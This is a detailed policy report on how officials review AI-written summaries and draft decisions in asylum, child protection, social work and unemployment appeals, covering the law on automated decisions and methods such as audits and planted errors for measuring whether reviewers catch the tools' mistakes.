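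In March 2026, Open Rights Group published a barristers' opinion it had commissioned, which focuses on applicants' rights. According to the group's *Home Office use of AI in asylum cases likely to be unlawful*, the opinion's main conclusion is that the failure to tell applicants about the tools is probably unlawful. The opinion also identifies possible breaches of data protection law, if applicants cannot correct an inaccurate summary of their personal information, and of the duty on public bodies to consider equality. Electronic Immigration Network notes that applicants could use these arguments to challenge decisions. The opinion is legal advice to a campaign group, not a court ruling, and the Home Office maintains that trained caseworkers make all the decisions.

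Whatever its legal force, the opinion points to a missing check. Only the applicant can see at once that a summary has left out the police visit. She knows her own story, has every reason to read carefully, and has no target to meet. Applicants may correct their interview record, but they cannot see the summary, and Turley wrote in August that the Home Office does not specifically tell them that it uses AI. Showing them the summary would have drawbacks, since many would need a translation and some would ask for changes that make no difference. But it would be one of the few checks that could catch an omitted fact without an official rereading the transcript.

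Outsiders also have little information about the tools. Neither appears on the government's public register of algorithms, though the Home Office says it is completing the entries retrospectively. On 8 June 2026 the information regulator, the ICO, allowed the department to withhold further material about how it evaluated the pilots (*Secretary of State for the Home Department (Home Office)*, 2026). The Home Office has not published the size of the quality sample or the distribution of reading times, which would help to settle the main uncertainties.

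### The possible inspection

Tuckett sent his report to the Home Secretary in March 2026, before the summary tool's rollout, so it does not settle the matter. Only six of the 252 officials surveyed had used the tool, and the report has one paragraph on AI.

In October 2026 the inspectorate asked Open Rights Group for more information about the tools while choosing its topics for the following year. It would not confirm, before publishing its priorities, whether it was considering an inspection, according to Bot Mutiny's *Home Office's OpenAI-Based Asylum Tools May Face UK Watchdog Probe, WIRED Reports* (2026). The data regulator is separately investigating the Home Office's refusal to disclose how staff use the tools and what training they received. The Home Office has promised to publish updated evaluations of the rollout.

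By the time any of these appear, the tool may have changed. OpenAI told WIRED that it would retire GPT-4 in January. Bot Mutiny says the tools use GPT-4, but Open Rights Group says they use GPT-4o, so it is unclear whether the retirement affects the Home Office directly. If the department switches models, the failure rates from the pilot and the spot checks will come from a tool that officials no longer use, and its specialists will have to start sampling again.

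## Other AI summaries and drafts in government work

Officials at the Home Office and many other public bodies work from text written by a language model. Another British agency gives its caseworkers AI summaries of reports about people who may be a danger to children, and social workers use AI to write up their conversations with families. Nevada has developed a tool that drafts rulings on unemployment benefits, and researchers in Colorado and Canada have tested models on old case files. Nobody has published how often reviewers catch these tools' errors, but the known errors show who tends to find mistakes and what helps them.

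### Referrals about people who work with children

The Disclosure and Barring Service (DBS) keeps the UK's lists of people who may not work with children or vulnerable adults. Many employers have a legal duty to refer staff who may pose a risk, and a triage caseworker reviews each referral first. The DBS now attaches an AI summary to every referral that arrives through its online portal. It published an entry on the tool in the government's register of algorithms in October 2026, which Illingworth (2026) quotes in *An AI Now Reads the Referrals That Decide Who Works With Children*. The asylum tools do not yet appear in the register.

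The tool combines three models. An Amazon model helps software search the referral documents, a small Nvidia model describes images, and OpenAI's GPT OSS 120B writes the summary. Each point has a citation to the document it came from. The summary is ready when a caseworker first opens the case.

About 16 caseworkers handle some 1,200 referrals a month, or three to four each per working day. A caseworker who did nothing but triage would have about two hours for each referral. Reading a 60-page file takes about 75 minutes at the speed assumed earlier for asylum transcripts, so caseworkers could read most files of that length in full, but it is not known whether they do.

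The DBS tested the tool on invented data, then on 15 redacted training cases and about 140 real ones. It has not published an accuracy figure. Even if all 140 real summaries had been sound, the true failure rate could be as high as 2% (the upper end of a 95% margin of error), or about 25 flawed summaries a month.

The DBS lists omissions and over-reliance among the risks. It has one automated check that the summary follows logically from the evidence and another that it stays within the passages the search returned. Illingworth points out that neither check can detect a page the search missed.

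Illingworth also objects that the DBS's remedy for over-reliance is to tell caseworkers to rely on the tool less. This is a little unfair, since the DBS also lists management oversight and quality assurance, which involve other people. It also requires caseworkers to review the source material, and anyone who did so would see the missing page. But caseworkers can read the summary first, and in the experiment with Amazon reviews, summaries influenced people more when they came first. The DBS could easily reduce this influence by showing the summary only after the caseworker has opened the documents.

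People whom the DBS intends to bar have some protection from errors, because the DBS writes to them with the information it is relying on and gives them eight weeks to reply. Nobody has the same chance to correct the mistake if a caseworker wrongly closes a referral because the summary left out the worst allegation. The person referred has no reason to complain, and the children at risk don't know the referral existed.

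### Social workers' case notes

Social workers use AI transcription tools to record a conversation, transcribe it and write the official note. One tool was in use in 85 local authorities in 2025 (Parker, 2026, *Scribe and prejudice*). The Ada Lovelace Institute, the British research institute where Parker works, published a study of these tools in February 2026. It covered 17 local authorities in England and Scotland, according to the social care advice organisation CASCAIDr (2026). Most of the 39 interviews were with social workers who had used the tools, and the others were with managers and technical experts, the researcher Oliver Bruff said in a webinar (CELCIS, *What are the impacts of using AI transcription tools in social care?*).

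Local authorities made social workers responsible for correcting the AI-drafted text but gave them little guidance on how to check it. Some went through it line by line and saved no time. Others spent two minutes looking for glaring errors before pasting the note into the authority's system. The two-minute checkers clearly saved more time than those who checked line by line, but the interviews don't show whether the people who saved the most time checked the least.

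A social worker who checks an AI-drafted note of an hour's conversation in two minutes is relying on memory rather than the transcript. Two minutes is enough to read about 480 words, while the conversation contains about 9,000 if people speak at 150 words a minute. Checking from memory can work because the social worker, unlike many asylum decision-makers, was present at the conversation. One social worker found that the tool had recorded signs of suicidal thoughts in a client who had never mentioned any, and removed them before the note went into the system.

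Memory is much less useful for finding omissions. Social workers praised the tools for recording things "they might otherwise forget", according to Professional Social Work's *Social workers at risk of legal action over AI inaccuracies*. But a worker who would have forgotten a fact is unlikely to notice that the tool left it out.

The transcript isn't wholly reliable either, because AI produced it. Bruff said these tools can perform worse for people with some accents or speech impediments. If the tool transcribes a client's words wrongly and the summary repeats the mistake, the note will match the transcript, and only the recording or someone who remembers the conversation can show that both are wrong.

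One social worker told the researchers that a colleague had not proofread notes properly, so wrong names or talk about a cat ended up on a child's file. Bruff said none of the interviewees thought AI errors were getting into their own records, but some had seen possible errors in colleagues' work.

Both can be true if the interviewees were more careful than their colleagues, but the colleagues whose notes contained mistakes might also have said they caught everything.

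Parker warns that a slight but persistent gender bias would be harder for a social worker to spot than a false statement. If a tool described women's needs in slightly milder terms than men's, each note would seem reasonable. The difference would show only in a comparison of many notes, which no individual social worker makes.

### What managers check

Most local authorities have little evidence about quality because they bought the tools to save time. One social worker said their team mostly talked about how people used the tool and how much time it saved. A manager wanted to test whether social workers could make two home visits a day instead of one. Parker argues that authorities should protect part of the saved time for reviewing the notes. Otherwise, staff will have less time to catch the errors that come with a faster service.

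Dumfries and Galloway Council in Scotland has tried to avoid this. Stephen Morgan, who runs its social work services, said in the same webinar that in a pilot the tool saved staff up to nine hours a week, and that the council does not use that time to give them more cases. The council has trained 1,100 staff, and about 300 use the tool regularly. They must edit every note.

The council's managers also check that records are personal to the child and don't look as though AI wrote them. That should improve the writing, but a manager who wasn't at the meeting can't tell from the note alone whether it is accurate. The check may even make errors harder to find later, because it removes the odd phrasing and gibberish that would make a reader more careful.

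Jed Meers of the University of York told the webinar about an experiment on how the public sees these checks. English carers read about an assessment of someone's care needs. In one version, the social worker took notes by hand. In the other two, an AI tool wrote a summary, and only one of these mentioned that a social worker had checked it. Ratings fell sharply on almost every measure when the check was not mentioned. When it was mentioned, the carers rated the AI version higher than handwritten notes on transparency and on whether the assessment gathered enough information, but lower on privacy and on treating the client as a person.

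Participants read only that a check took place. A social worker could truthfully say they had checked a note after skimming it for two minutes or after spending an hour on it, so the public's support depends on an assurance that covers very different amounts of work.

Parker accepts that AI notes, used responsibly, could be as good as an overstretched social worker's, or better. The interviews don't show whether this is true, because nobody compared the two kinds of note with recordings of the same conversations.

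### Nevada's draft rulings

People in Nevada who disagree with a decision on unemployment benefits can appeal. An official called a referee hears both sides and writes a ruling. Route Fifty's *Nevada turns to AI to speed up unemployment appeals* (2025) describes a Google tool the state is adding to this process. Software transcribes the Zoom hearing, and the tool compares the transcript with relevant cases and with state and federal law, then recommends a decision. The referee has to verify the findings and the law.

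In March 2026, Nevada's employment department was preparing to launch its AI tool for unemployment appeals within weeks, according to The Nevada Independent's *Nevada will use AI for unemployment appeals. Some lawmakers are skeptical*. The department says the tool can produce a ruling in five minutes and that human review takes another 10 to 30. Without the tool, the work takes between 10 minutes and several hours. An earlier Nevada Independent article gave an average of three hours.

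For the average case, a referee who reviewed a draft for 30 minutes would save two and a half hours. For the simplest cases, a 10-minute review would save nothing. Thirty minutes is also not enough to reread everything, since the transcript of a one-hour hearing alone would take about 37 minutes to read. A referee who conducted the hearing may not need to reread the whole transcript, but would still have to look at documents that nobody discussed.

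Morgan Shah of the legal aid organisation Nevada Legal Services made this objection in 2024. Okemwa, a journalist at Windows Central, quoted Shah as saying the state would save the time it wanted only "if the review is very cursory". The department's figures don't quite support this, since a half-hour review is more than cursory and still saves time on the average case. But shorter reviews save the department more time, so managers with a backlog will have a reason to prefer the 10-minute review.

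When the department tested the tool on old appeals, its staff found that the tool sometimes cited the wrong Nevada law and did not gather information from all the documents. Christopher Sewell, the department's director, says the department has fixed both faults.

The contract requires a 90% success rate, measured by the share of decisions that state workers judge correct. This standard is looser than it sounds because a ruling can reach the right result for the wrong reason, and the parties need the reasons to take the case further. If referees upheld the original decision in 80% of appeals, a program that always upheld it would also score 80% without reading anything. The workers may also judge too generously if they see the tool's answer before reaching their own.

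A tool that is wrong in 10% of cases can still improve the service, depending on how often referees make mistakes without it. Let *u* be the referees' error rate without the tool and *e* the tool's error rate. If referees never spoil a correct draft, the tool avoids adding errors as long as the detection rate *d* is at least

*d* = 1 − (*u* ÷ *e*).

| Referees' error rate without the tool | Share of the tool's errors they must catch |
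|---|---|
| 2% | 80% |
| 5% | 50% |
| 8% | 20% |
| 10% or more | None |

The Nevada Independent gives no error rate for the referees' own rulings, but Magesh and colleagues cite estimates that 20% to 40% of decisions in a federal workers' compensation system are wrong. If the referees were wrong that often, a tool that met Nevada's standard would reduce errors even if nobody checked it. If they are wrong only 2% of the time, they would have to catch four out of five of the tool's mistakes to do as well as before. When a suggestion was wrong, the food-stamp caseworkers gave the right answer less than a third of the time, even on easy questions, although they had no file to check.

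### Comparing drafts of the same Colorado claim

Colorado's trial of AI-drafted follow-up questions found no overall gain in speed or quality, but its design gives some information about omissions. Magesh and colleagues assigned each of 200 old claims to four adjudicators, two with the tool and two without, so quality staff could compare different adjudicators' questions about the same claim.

Comparing two adjudicators' questionnaires for the same claim makes a missing question much easier to notice. If a worker says she quit because the warehouse was unsafe, and only one adjudicator asks whether she reported the danger, a reviewer who saw only the other questionnaire might think it adequate. The comparison won't reveal a question that both adjudicators missed, but the reviewer doesn't have to think of every question alone.

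The results suggest that the tool helped people who tended to miss topics. Two adjudicators said that it often suggested topics they might not otherwise have pursued. Quality staff strongly preferred the questionnaires these two wrote with the tool to those they wrote without it, and the gap between their work and their colleagues' disappeared when they used it. The finding is tentative because it rests on only two people, whom the researchers grouped by their answers to a survey after the trial. It suggests that a model can reduce human omissions as well as cause them.

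Reviewers also compared 90 pairs of questionnaires, each made up of an unedited one from the model and the one the department had originally sent. They preferred the model's version in 54% of pairs and the department's in 31%. The difference could be due to chance (p = 0.1). If it is real, the tool could help most during a backlog, when the department's own questions are probably worst, but adjudicators also have the least time to edit the drafts then.

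### Case notes in Canadian child welfare

*The Promises and Perils of using LLMs for Effective Public Services* (Moon, Tamura and colleagues, 2026) reports that a language model tested on case notes from a large Canadian child welfare agency did worse on longer cases. The research used closed cases, so no caseworker relied on the results.

Each family had a service plan with activities such as a parent learning to control his anger, and caseworkers wrote a note about every contact. The researchers had Llama 3.1, a small model that can run on an agency's own computers, summarise each note and then answer yes or no to whether the summary showed progress on a planned activity. One researcher read the same 6,031 notes from 100 families and settled unclear ones with two colleagues from the agency.

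The table gives their agreement as Cohen's kappa, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The reading times assume 240 words a minute, and the last column is calculated from the published error rates.

| Length of case | Time to read one family's notes | Kappa | Model's "yes" answers that were wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 145 days | 20 minutes | 0.60 | 21% |
| 146 to 232 days | 40 minutes | 0.55 | 23% |
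| 233 to 387 days | 69 minutes | 0.40 | 26% |
| 388 days or more | 124 minutes | 0.47 | 35% |

The model was therefore less reliable on the files that take longest to read, the ones a busy caseworker would most want summarised. An agency that tested a tool only on short files would overestimate its reliability.

In most of its errors, the model reported progress that had not happened. In the longest cases, new problems often took priority over the plan. For example, a plan might ask a parent to communicate better with a child, but the parent might then be put under house arrest and be unable to visit. Caseworkers wrote many notes about such crises, and the model tended to count these notes as work on the plan. A manager who relied on its answers could think that a family was moving towards its goals while the caseworker was dealing with an emergency.

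The model also misread professional language. It treated any mention of safety or support as relevant to a "safety plan" or a "support system", which have specific meanings in child welfare. It missed relevant notes that used a hospital's initials or referred to "Form 1", a mental health term that a local caseworker would recognise. Because the researchers had removed names for privacy, the model confused one family member's actions with another's.

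Some of the disagreements were judgment calls rather than clear errors by the model. In one case, the parents were supposed to work with a mediator, but the caseworker unwillingly ended up mediating between them. The researchers' colleagues at the agency saw reasons both for and against counting this as progress. Moon and colleagues conclude that such judgments need social work training and that caseworkers should keep their discretion.

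Llama 3.1 is an old and small model by the standards of late 2026. A stronger one would probably understand the abbreviations, but it would still need an up-to-date plan to compare the notes with. The Colorado researchers also used small models, because the department required its claims data to stay on its own secure system. Agencies with the most sensitive files may therefore not have the best models, and their officials may have more errors to catch than published tests of those models suggest.

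### Who found the errors

People found the known errors in different ways, and what they could compare the text with mattered at least as much as their job:

| Error | Who found it | What they could compare it with |
|---|---|---|
| Invented suicidal thoughts in a social work note | The social worker | Their memory of the conversation |
| Wrong names and talk about a cat on a child's file | A colleague | Nothing else, since the error was obvious |
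| Wrong law and ignored documents in Nevada | Department staff | Old appeals that referees had already decided |
| Notes wrongly marked as progress in Canada | Researchers | Their own reading of every note |
| A non-existent policy note in an asylum refusal | A judge | The reference in the refusal letter |

The last error comes from the Moroccan woman's case, and the use of AI there is only alleged.

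The reviewing official caught a fabrication because they had been part of the conversation. DBS caseworkers did not witness the events in a referral, so they have only the documents to go on. A colleague who reads a file later can catch an absurd mistake, such as a cat on a child's record, but is much less likely to question a plausible but false sentence about suicidal thoughts.

Only the Nevada tests found material that a tool had failed to use. The department knew what the file contained and had time to look for faults before anyone depended on the result. An official with 10 minutes for a review doesn't have that time, and knows the file only if they learned it at the hearing.

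The affected person found none of these errors, and often has little chance to. In Nevada, claimants receive a written ruling and know what they said at the hearing, so they are well placed to notice a missing fact. But state senator Dina Neal objects that the department will use the tool on people's appeals without their knowledge, and a claimant who doesn't know AI drafted the ruling may not think to check whether it ignored a document. Morgan mentioned adults who ask to see their childhood files. They may be the first to notice that a note misrepresents their family, years after anyone used it to make a decision.

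Outsiders usually see only the finished decision, so a judge can check whether a cited document exists but not what a summary left out. Researchers and auditors can check for omissions if the agency gives them the source record, as the Canadian agency did.

### Why incident reports give no error rates

Known incidents include only the errors that someone noticed and reported. Nobody knows how many notes the social workers in the study had written with AI, so the false record of suicidal thoughts could be one mistake in a hundred notes or one in a hundred thousand. Bruff said it is hard to know how often errors occur, because local authorities have mainly evaluated how much time the tools save.

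The number of known incidents can rise as reviewing improves. Suppose two offices each produce 1,000 notes with the same tool, and 50 notes in each office contain an error. Staff in the first office check carefully and find and report 40 of the errors. Staff in the second skim and find five. The first office appears to have eight times as many errors, but only 10 remain in its files, compared with 45 in the second.

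Incident lists are also misleading about which errors are common. Suppose a tool produces 40 summaries with an invented fact and 40 that leave out an important one. If reviewers notice half of the inventions but only 5% of the omissions, the agency will know about 20 inventions and two omissions. It could easily conclude that invention is the tool's main problem and add citations. That would do little about the 38 omissions nobody noticed.

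Retelling an incident can also make a successful check look like a failed one. CARE (2026), summarising the Ada Lovelace study, reports that false warnings of suicidal thoughts have appeared in official records. According to Bruff and Professional Social Work, the social worker caught the false statement before it reached the record.

The lack of published errors at the DBS is just as hard to interpret. Its summaries may be very good, but a triage caseworker who trusted a summary and closed the referral would have no reason to report a problem. The tool had also been on the public register for only about a month when Illingworth wrote about it.

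## Legal standards for human review and ways to measure it

An agency can't learn from incident reports how often its officials catch a tool's errors. Yet the legality of a decision can depend on whether an official really reviewed it, because European and British law treat human and automated decisions differently. The data protection rules refer to profiling, the automated evaluation of a person, a term that fits a risk score much better than a summary.

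### When a score counts as the decision

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal or similarly serious effects on them. The right does not apply if the person consents, if a contract requires the decision, or if a law authorises it and protects the person's interests. Public agencies would mostly rely on the last exception.

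In December 2023, the EU's Court of Justice made it harder for organisations to avoid the rule on "solely" automated decisions by having someone sign each result. A lender had refused someone a loan after receiving a poor score from the German credit agency SCHUFA, which argued that it only supplied a number and that the lender made the decision. The court ruled that calculating the score was itself an automated decision if the lender drew heavily on it. Otherwise the applicant would have had no protection, because SCHUFA could say that the lender had decided, and the lender could say that its employee had.

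Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, conclude that whether a decision counts as automated depends on how much a system's score determined the outcome, even if the person responsible had real power to decide otherwise. That test is sensible, but they also consider it almost impossible for an outsider to prove that a person actually made a decision. An override rate doesn't prove this either.

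The ruling concerned a probability score. A drafted refusal is similar because it proposes an outcome. Since a summary proposes no outcome, an agency could argue that no automated decision took place, even if the official read nothing else.

Rijo (2026), in *Explaining automated decision-making*, links the rule to an €825 million fine for Uber, so it can bring heavy penalties, at least for companies. The EU may still change it, as the European Commission has proposed rewriting Article 22 as part of a package to simplify digital laws. An early compromise text among the member states appeared to drop that change, according to EDRi's *Assessment of the first draft* (2026), an analysis by a network of digital rights groups. The member states agreed their position on 21 October, according to the Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026). Parliament should settle its own by February, according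 to Rudl (2026), in *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz*, and only then can the two sides negotiate. The original Article 22 therefore still applies in December 2026.

### A law that names automation bias

The EU's AI Act regulates the review itself. Article 14 requires companies that develop high-risk AI systems to design them so that people can oversee them effectively. Reviewers must be able to remain aware of the tendency of "automatically relying or over-relying on the output", which the Act calls automation bias. Under Article 26, the organisation using the system must assign oversight to people who have the competence, training, authority and support they need. High-risk uses include asylum and criminal proceedings.

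Laux and Ruschemeier believe this is the first EU law to name a cognitive bias, and they find its division of duties lopsided. The provider must make reviewers aware of automation bias, but the agency controls many of its causes, such as workload. They also worry that providers will meet their duty with just a notice. The experiments with students support that worry, because warnings did not stop people from following wrong advice. Laux and Ruschemeier read the word "effectively" as requiring measures that reduce the bias, and they argue that agencies should share the duty. No court has been able to confirm that reading, because the rules are not yet in force.

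A 2026 amendment postponed the rules for asylum, benefits and similar uses until 2 December 2027, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline that its researchers updated in October 2026. The technical standards that should explain how to comply are also late. The standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025, and by October 2026 they had published only one of the standards for high-risk systems, the one on quality management.

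Some summary tools may still be exempt, because the Act excludes certain tools that pose no significant risk, including those that only do preparatory work for an assessment. The provider judges whether its own tool qualifies. Tools that profile people can't use the exemption, so most risk scores about individuals will stay covered, but a company could argue that summarising an interview is only preparatory work. Laux and Ruschemeier object that officials can rely too much on a system that only supports their decision, which the exemptions don't account for.

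### The UK's test of meaningful involvement

The UK kept the GDPR after leaving the EU but has since replaced Article 22. Under *Part 5 Data protection and privacy* of the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, a decision is solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. Anyone applying this test must consider how much the decision relies on profiling. The change took effect on 5 February 2026 and does not cover earlier decisions, according to Erskine-Fox in *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world*.

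The new law is more permissive than the old one. An organisation may now automate most significant decisions if it tells people about them, lets them comment on and contest the result, and has a human review it on request. Tighter limits apply to decisions that use sensitive information such as religion, political opinions or sexuality, which many asylum claims contain. With Parliament's approval, ministers can also make regulations specifying that certain kinds of case do or do not have meaningful human involvement.

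The ICO's *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026), the information regulator's draft guidance, lists what the person involved should do:

- review the decision at a point where this can affect the outcome
- have the ability to influence the outcome
- have the discretion and authority to change it
- understand the system's logic, outputs, limitations and risks
- take into account the relevant data and factors behind the decision.

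A person should review every decision, and the organisation should record how they do it. Occasional spot checks are not enough, because the decisions nobody checks have no human involvement. Reviewing a case only after a complaint doesn't count as human involvement either. The ICO's *What are the ADM safeguards?* calls that human intervention, a remedy for people who have already received an automated decision.

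This is close to substantive review, but the list doesn't mention time, and it handles omitted facts badly. Suppose an official reads only the summary of the asylum interview, weighs it carefully and writes her own refusal. She has authority, understands the tool and considers every fact behind her decision, but the summary omitted the police visit. She could argue that she met every criterion, although the ICO could reply that "relevant data" includes the whole transcript.

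The ICO's guidance was still a consultation draft when the regulator last updated it in March. *Automated decision-making, including profiling* (2026) explains that the guidance will inform a statutory code of practice. On 13 November, the ICO's *AdTech 3.0* (2026) still described the guidance on AI and automated decisions as "forthcoming". The statutory test is therefore in force without final official guidance on how to meet it.

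Organisations may also misjudge whether their decisions are automated. When the ICO examined automated recruitment tools, most employers thought they were using the tools only to support human decisions, but the evidence suggested they were not. Nobody has published a similar inquiry into British government casework.

### Whether people can do what the rules require

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green examined 41 policies that require human oversight. He argued that they assume people can oversee algorithms effectively, which has not been shown. In his view the policies are not only ineffective but harmful, because the promise of a human check makes it easier to justify a faulty tool and shifts blame from the agency and its supplier to frontline staff. He proposed that an agency should first have to justify using an algorithm at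 all and provide evidence that its form of oversight works. The public should then be able to review the plan and reject it.

Experiments published since then support Green's demand for evidence more than they support a blanket claim that people can't oversee machines. Food-stamp caseworkers caught few wrong suggestions, while law students given cited passages corrected most of their AI assistant's mistakes. Call workers in Allegheny County resisted many scores that were too low. How well people review depends on the task and the material they have, so an agency can't assume that its own officials will do well or badly.

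Ruschemeier and Hondrich (2024), in *Automation bias in public administration*, criticise the law's division between automated and human decisions. An official can formally make a decision that a machine has largely determined, and officials' real influence varies by degrees. For example, one official reads the transcript before the summary, another skims it afterwards, and a third just signs the draft. Any legal cutoff will therefore treat some similar cases differently.

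Under the new British rules, a person has a right to information about a decision and to a human review of it if a machine decided alone. These rights don't apply if an official took a meaningful part. So an applicant whose official did just enough to count as meaningfully involved can end up with neither a thorough review nor the safeguards against a machine's mistakes. Giving the same safeguards to everyone whose decision involved an AI draft would make this distinction matter less, though agencies would have to handle more challenges.

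Defenders of human oversight reply that it has purposes besides catching errors. *Better Together?* (Corrêa, Garsia and Elbi, 2025), which is unrelated to Grimon and Mills's trial of the same name, gives two. A person can answer for a decision, which software can't, and can respond to someone's circumstances with empathy. These reasons would still apply if officials detected few errors. But, as Green complains, making a caseworker answerable for a mistake she had no time to find gives the applicant someone to blame without improving the decision. Corrêa and colleagues also find that the AI Act only partly supports these purposes, in part because it gives too little detail about how organisations should arrange oversight.

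In *Institutionalised Distrust and Human Oversight of Artificial Intelligence* (2024), Johann Laux suggests that agencies could design oversight of AI the way democracies already oversee officials. Democracies expect officials to be fallible and limit the damage by requiring reasons, sharing decisions among several people and letting others review them. For American law, Caputo's *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement* (2026) proposes "deference to audit", under which courts would give more weight to the decisions of agencies that had audited their AI tools against set standards. This would reward testing, but an audit of the tool alone would not show whether officials catch its errors.

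Both Green's demand and these replies therefore lead to the same practical problem of measuring what reviewers do.

### Logs of time and opened files

The easiest way to measure human review is to have case software log whether the official opened the transcript, which pages appeared on the screen and for how long, and whether this happened before or after the official opened the summary. Laux and Ruschemeier suggest that if a dispute reached court, experts could look for signs of inattention in the time stamps, though a single decision would rarely prove automation bias.

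A log can show that a proper review did not happen, but it can't show that one did. An official who had a 50-page transcript open for six minutes did not read it all. But a file may have been open during lunch, and an official who looked at page 31 may not have understood why the police visit mattered. Many of the medical students who opened the page on the dangerous medicine prescribed it anyway.

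Logs also become less useful once managers set targets based on them. If managers require 40 minutes on each transcript, officials can leave it open for 40 minutes without reading it. Logging only changes to the draft would be worse, because it would draw attention to officials who disagree with the machine's output, as in the Polish job centres.

### Blind second decisions

A better way to measure human review is to have a second official decide a random sample of cases from the source record, without seeing the draft or the first official's decision. If, for example, the draft leaves out a police visit that the second official relies on, comparing the two decisions reveals the omission.

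Officials also disagree when no machine is involved, so the agency needs a baseline to avoid attributing all disagreement to the tool. Suppose two officials working without drafts reach different outcomes on 30 of 200 claims, or 15%, while an official with a draft and one without differ on 44, or 22%. Only the seven extra percentage points could be due to the draft, and with 200 claims even that gap could be chance.

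The method takes a good deal of time. An unaided review took 72 minutes in the Home Office pilot, so repeating one review in ten would add about seven minutes per claim, nearly a third of the time the summary saves. This excludes the time needed to write a second decision.

Comparing two officials' decisions on the same case does not reveal a fact that both overlooked. It can also miss a bad review if the agency compares only outcomes, because two officials may refuse the same claim for different reasons, one of them wrong. The second decision can't be treated as the correct answer either. Laux and Ruschemeier point out that nothing outside a legal procedure establishes the correct result, so one decision can be checked only against another. Where the two officials differ, a third person should check the record to establish which facts each had missed.

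### Random audits and the number of errors needed

An auditor can compare each sampled draft with the source record, list the draft's errors, and check which ones reached the final decision. This measures how often reviewers catch real errors, including omitted facts, as long as the auditor reads the record before the draft. The Home Office's monthly quality checks do not examine the AI summary, so they cannot measure this.

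The difficulty is finding enough errors. To estimate a detection rate *d* to within a margin *m*, with 95% confidence, the number of errors needed is about

*n* = 1.96² × *d* × (1 − *d*) ÷ *m*².

If officials catch about 80% of errors, measuring that rate to within 10 percentage points takes a sample of 62 errors (3.84 × 0.8 × 0.2 ÷ 0.01). If they caught 50 of the 62, the true rate would probably be between about 70% and 90%. Narrowing the margin to five points would take 246 errors.

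An audit has to read many sound drafts to collect 62 flawed ones. The hours below assume 72 minutes for each transcript:

| Share of drafts that are wrong | Drafts to audit | Auditors' time |
|---|---|---|
| 22% | 282 | 338 hours |
| 9% | 689 | 827 hours |
| 5% | 1,240 | 1,488 hours |
| 1% | 6,200 | 7,440 hours |

The better the tool, the more work it takes to find out whether anyone is checking its output. These figures cover all errors together. An agency that wanted separate rates for invented and left-out facts would need about 62 errors of each type.

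The formula also treats each error as a separate test. If five officials reviewed all 62 and two of them never opened the transcript, the result would depend mostly on which five the agency had picked. Spreading the errors over many officials is better.

Auditors miss errors too, but an agency can estimate how many. Suppose two auditors separately read the same drafts. The first finds 40 errors and the second finds 30, of which 24 are the same. The second auditor caught 24 of the first one's 40, or 60%, so the second auditor's 30 errors are probably about 60% of the total, which would be about 50. Together they found 46, so both missed about four. This estimate is too low if some errors are hard for everyone to see, as omitted facts often are.

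### Planted errors

An agency can measure how well reviewers catch errors by planting known errors in the drafts, instead of searching for real ones. Airport security has done this for years with software called Threat Image Projection, which inserts a picture of a weapon into the X-ray image of a real bag while an officer is working. If the officer flags the bag, the software shows that the weapon was a test image, and if the officer clears it, a message reports the miss. Supervisors can then see how often officers find weapons, which ordinary records would hardly show because real weapons are so rare.

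Draft One, a product of the American police equipment company Axon, drafts police reports from the audio of officers' body cameras. Departments can turn on a setting that inserts obvious errors, which the officer has to remove before submitting the report. This tests whether the officer read the draft at all, but someone who deletes an absurd sentence may still accept a plausible error about who threw the first punch.

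The detection rate depends largely on which errors are planted. Participants in the experiment by Beck and colleagues caught most swapped digits but missed most figures that violated a definition. An agency that planted only typing errors could therefore report a high detection rate while its officials missed most misapplied rules. Planted errors should match the mistakes that the agency's audits have found in its own tool, in roughly the same proportions, and should include omissions. The agency can create an omission by deleting a sentence from a sound summary, but an expert must first read the transcript and choose an important fact to leave out.

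Planting errors also changes the behaviour it is meant to measure. It makes errors more common, and people find more of what they see often, so the measured detection rate will probably be higher than the rate without planting. This change can be useful, because it gives officials more reason to check. In the simple model of checking, a 20-minute check that finds 80% of errors is worthwhile for an official at a 1% error rate only if missing an error is worse for them than losing 2,500 minutes. If planting raises the share of drafts with errors to 5%, the threshold falls to 500 minutes. This works only if missing a planted error is as serious for the official as missing a real one, and the effect ends when the planting stops.

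### Errors in live cases

Airport screening software reveals a test image within seconds, while the bag is still on the belt. An asylum refusal might go out days after an official missed a planted error. If an agency planted 62 errors in live claims and officials caught 80%, about 12 would remain, and the agency would have to remove each one before sending the decision. The software would need to block those decisions automatically, because a supervisor working from a list will eventually miss one.

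Removing the planted error might not undo its effect. If it claimed that the applicant had gone home for a month in 2022, an official who catches it will already have read the rest of the interview with some suspicion, and may keep a vague doubt about her honesty. Data protection law also requires personal information to be accurate, which makes it hard to justify deliberately adding a false statement to a real person's file. Deleting a fact instead avoids the false statement, but the official might then decide the case without that fact.

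Closed cases are safer for testing because the agency can put old claims, with the names and dates changed, into officials' ordinary queues and prevent the resulting decisions from taking effect. Officials may recognise some of them, and each one takes time away from people who are waiting. Reviewing 62 test claims at 49 minutes each would take about 51 hours. Fictional cases would be harder to recognise but take longer to write convincingly.

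To be fair to staff, the agency should tell them that some drafts contain errors planted as tests, but not which drafts, and should tell them afterwards what they missed. It should not discipline anyone over a single miss, because a good reviewer who catches 80% of errors will still miss about one test in five.
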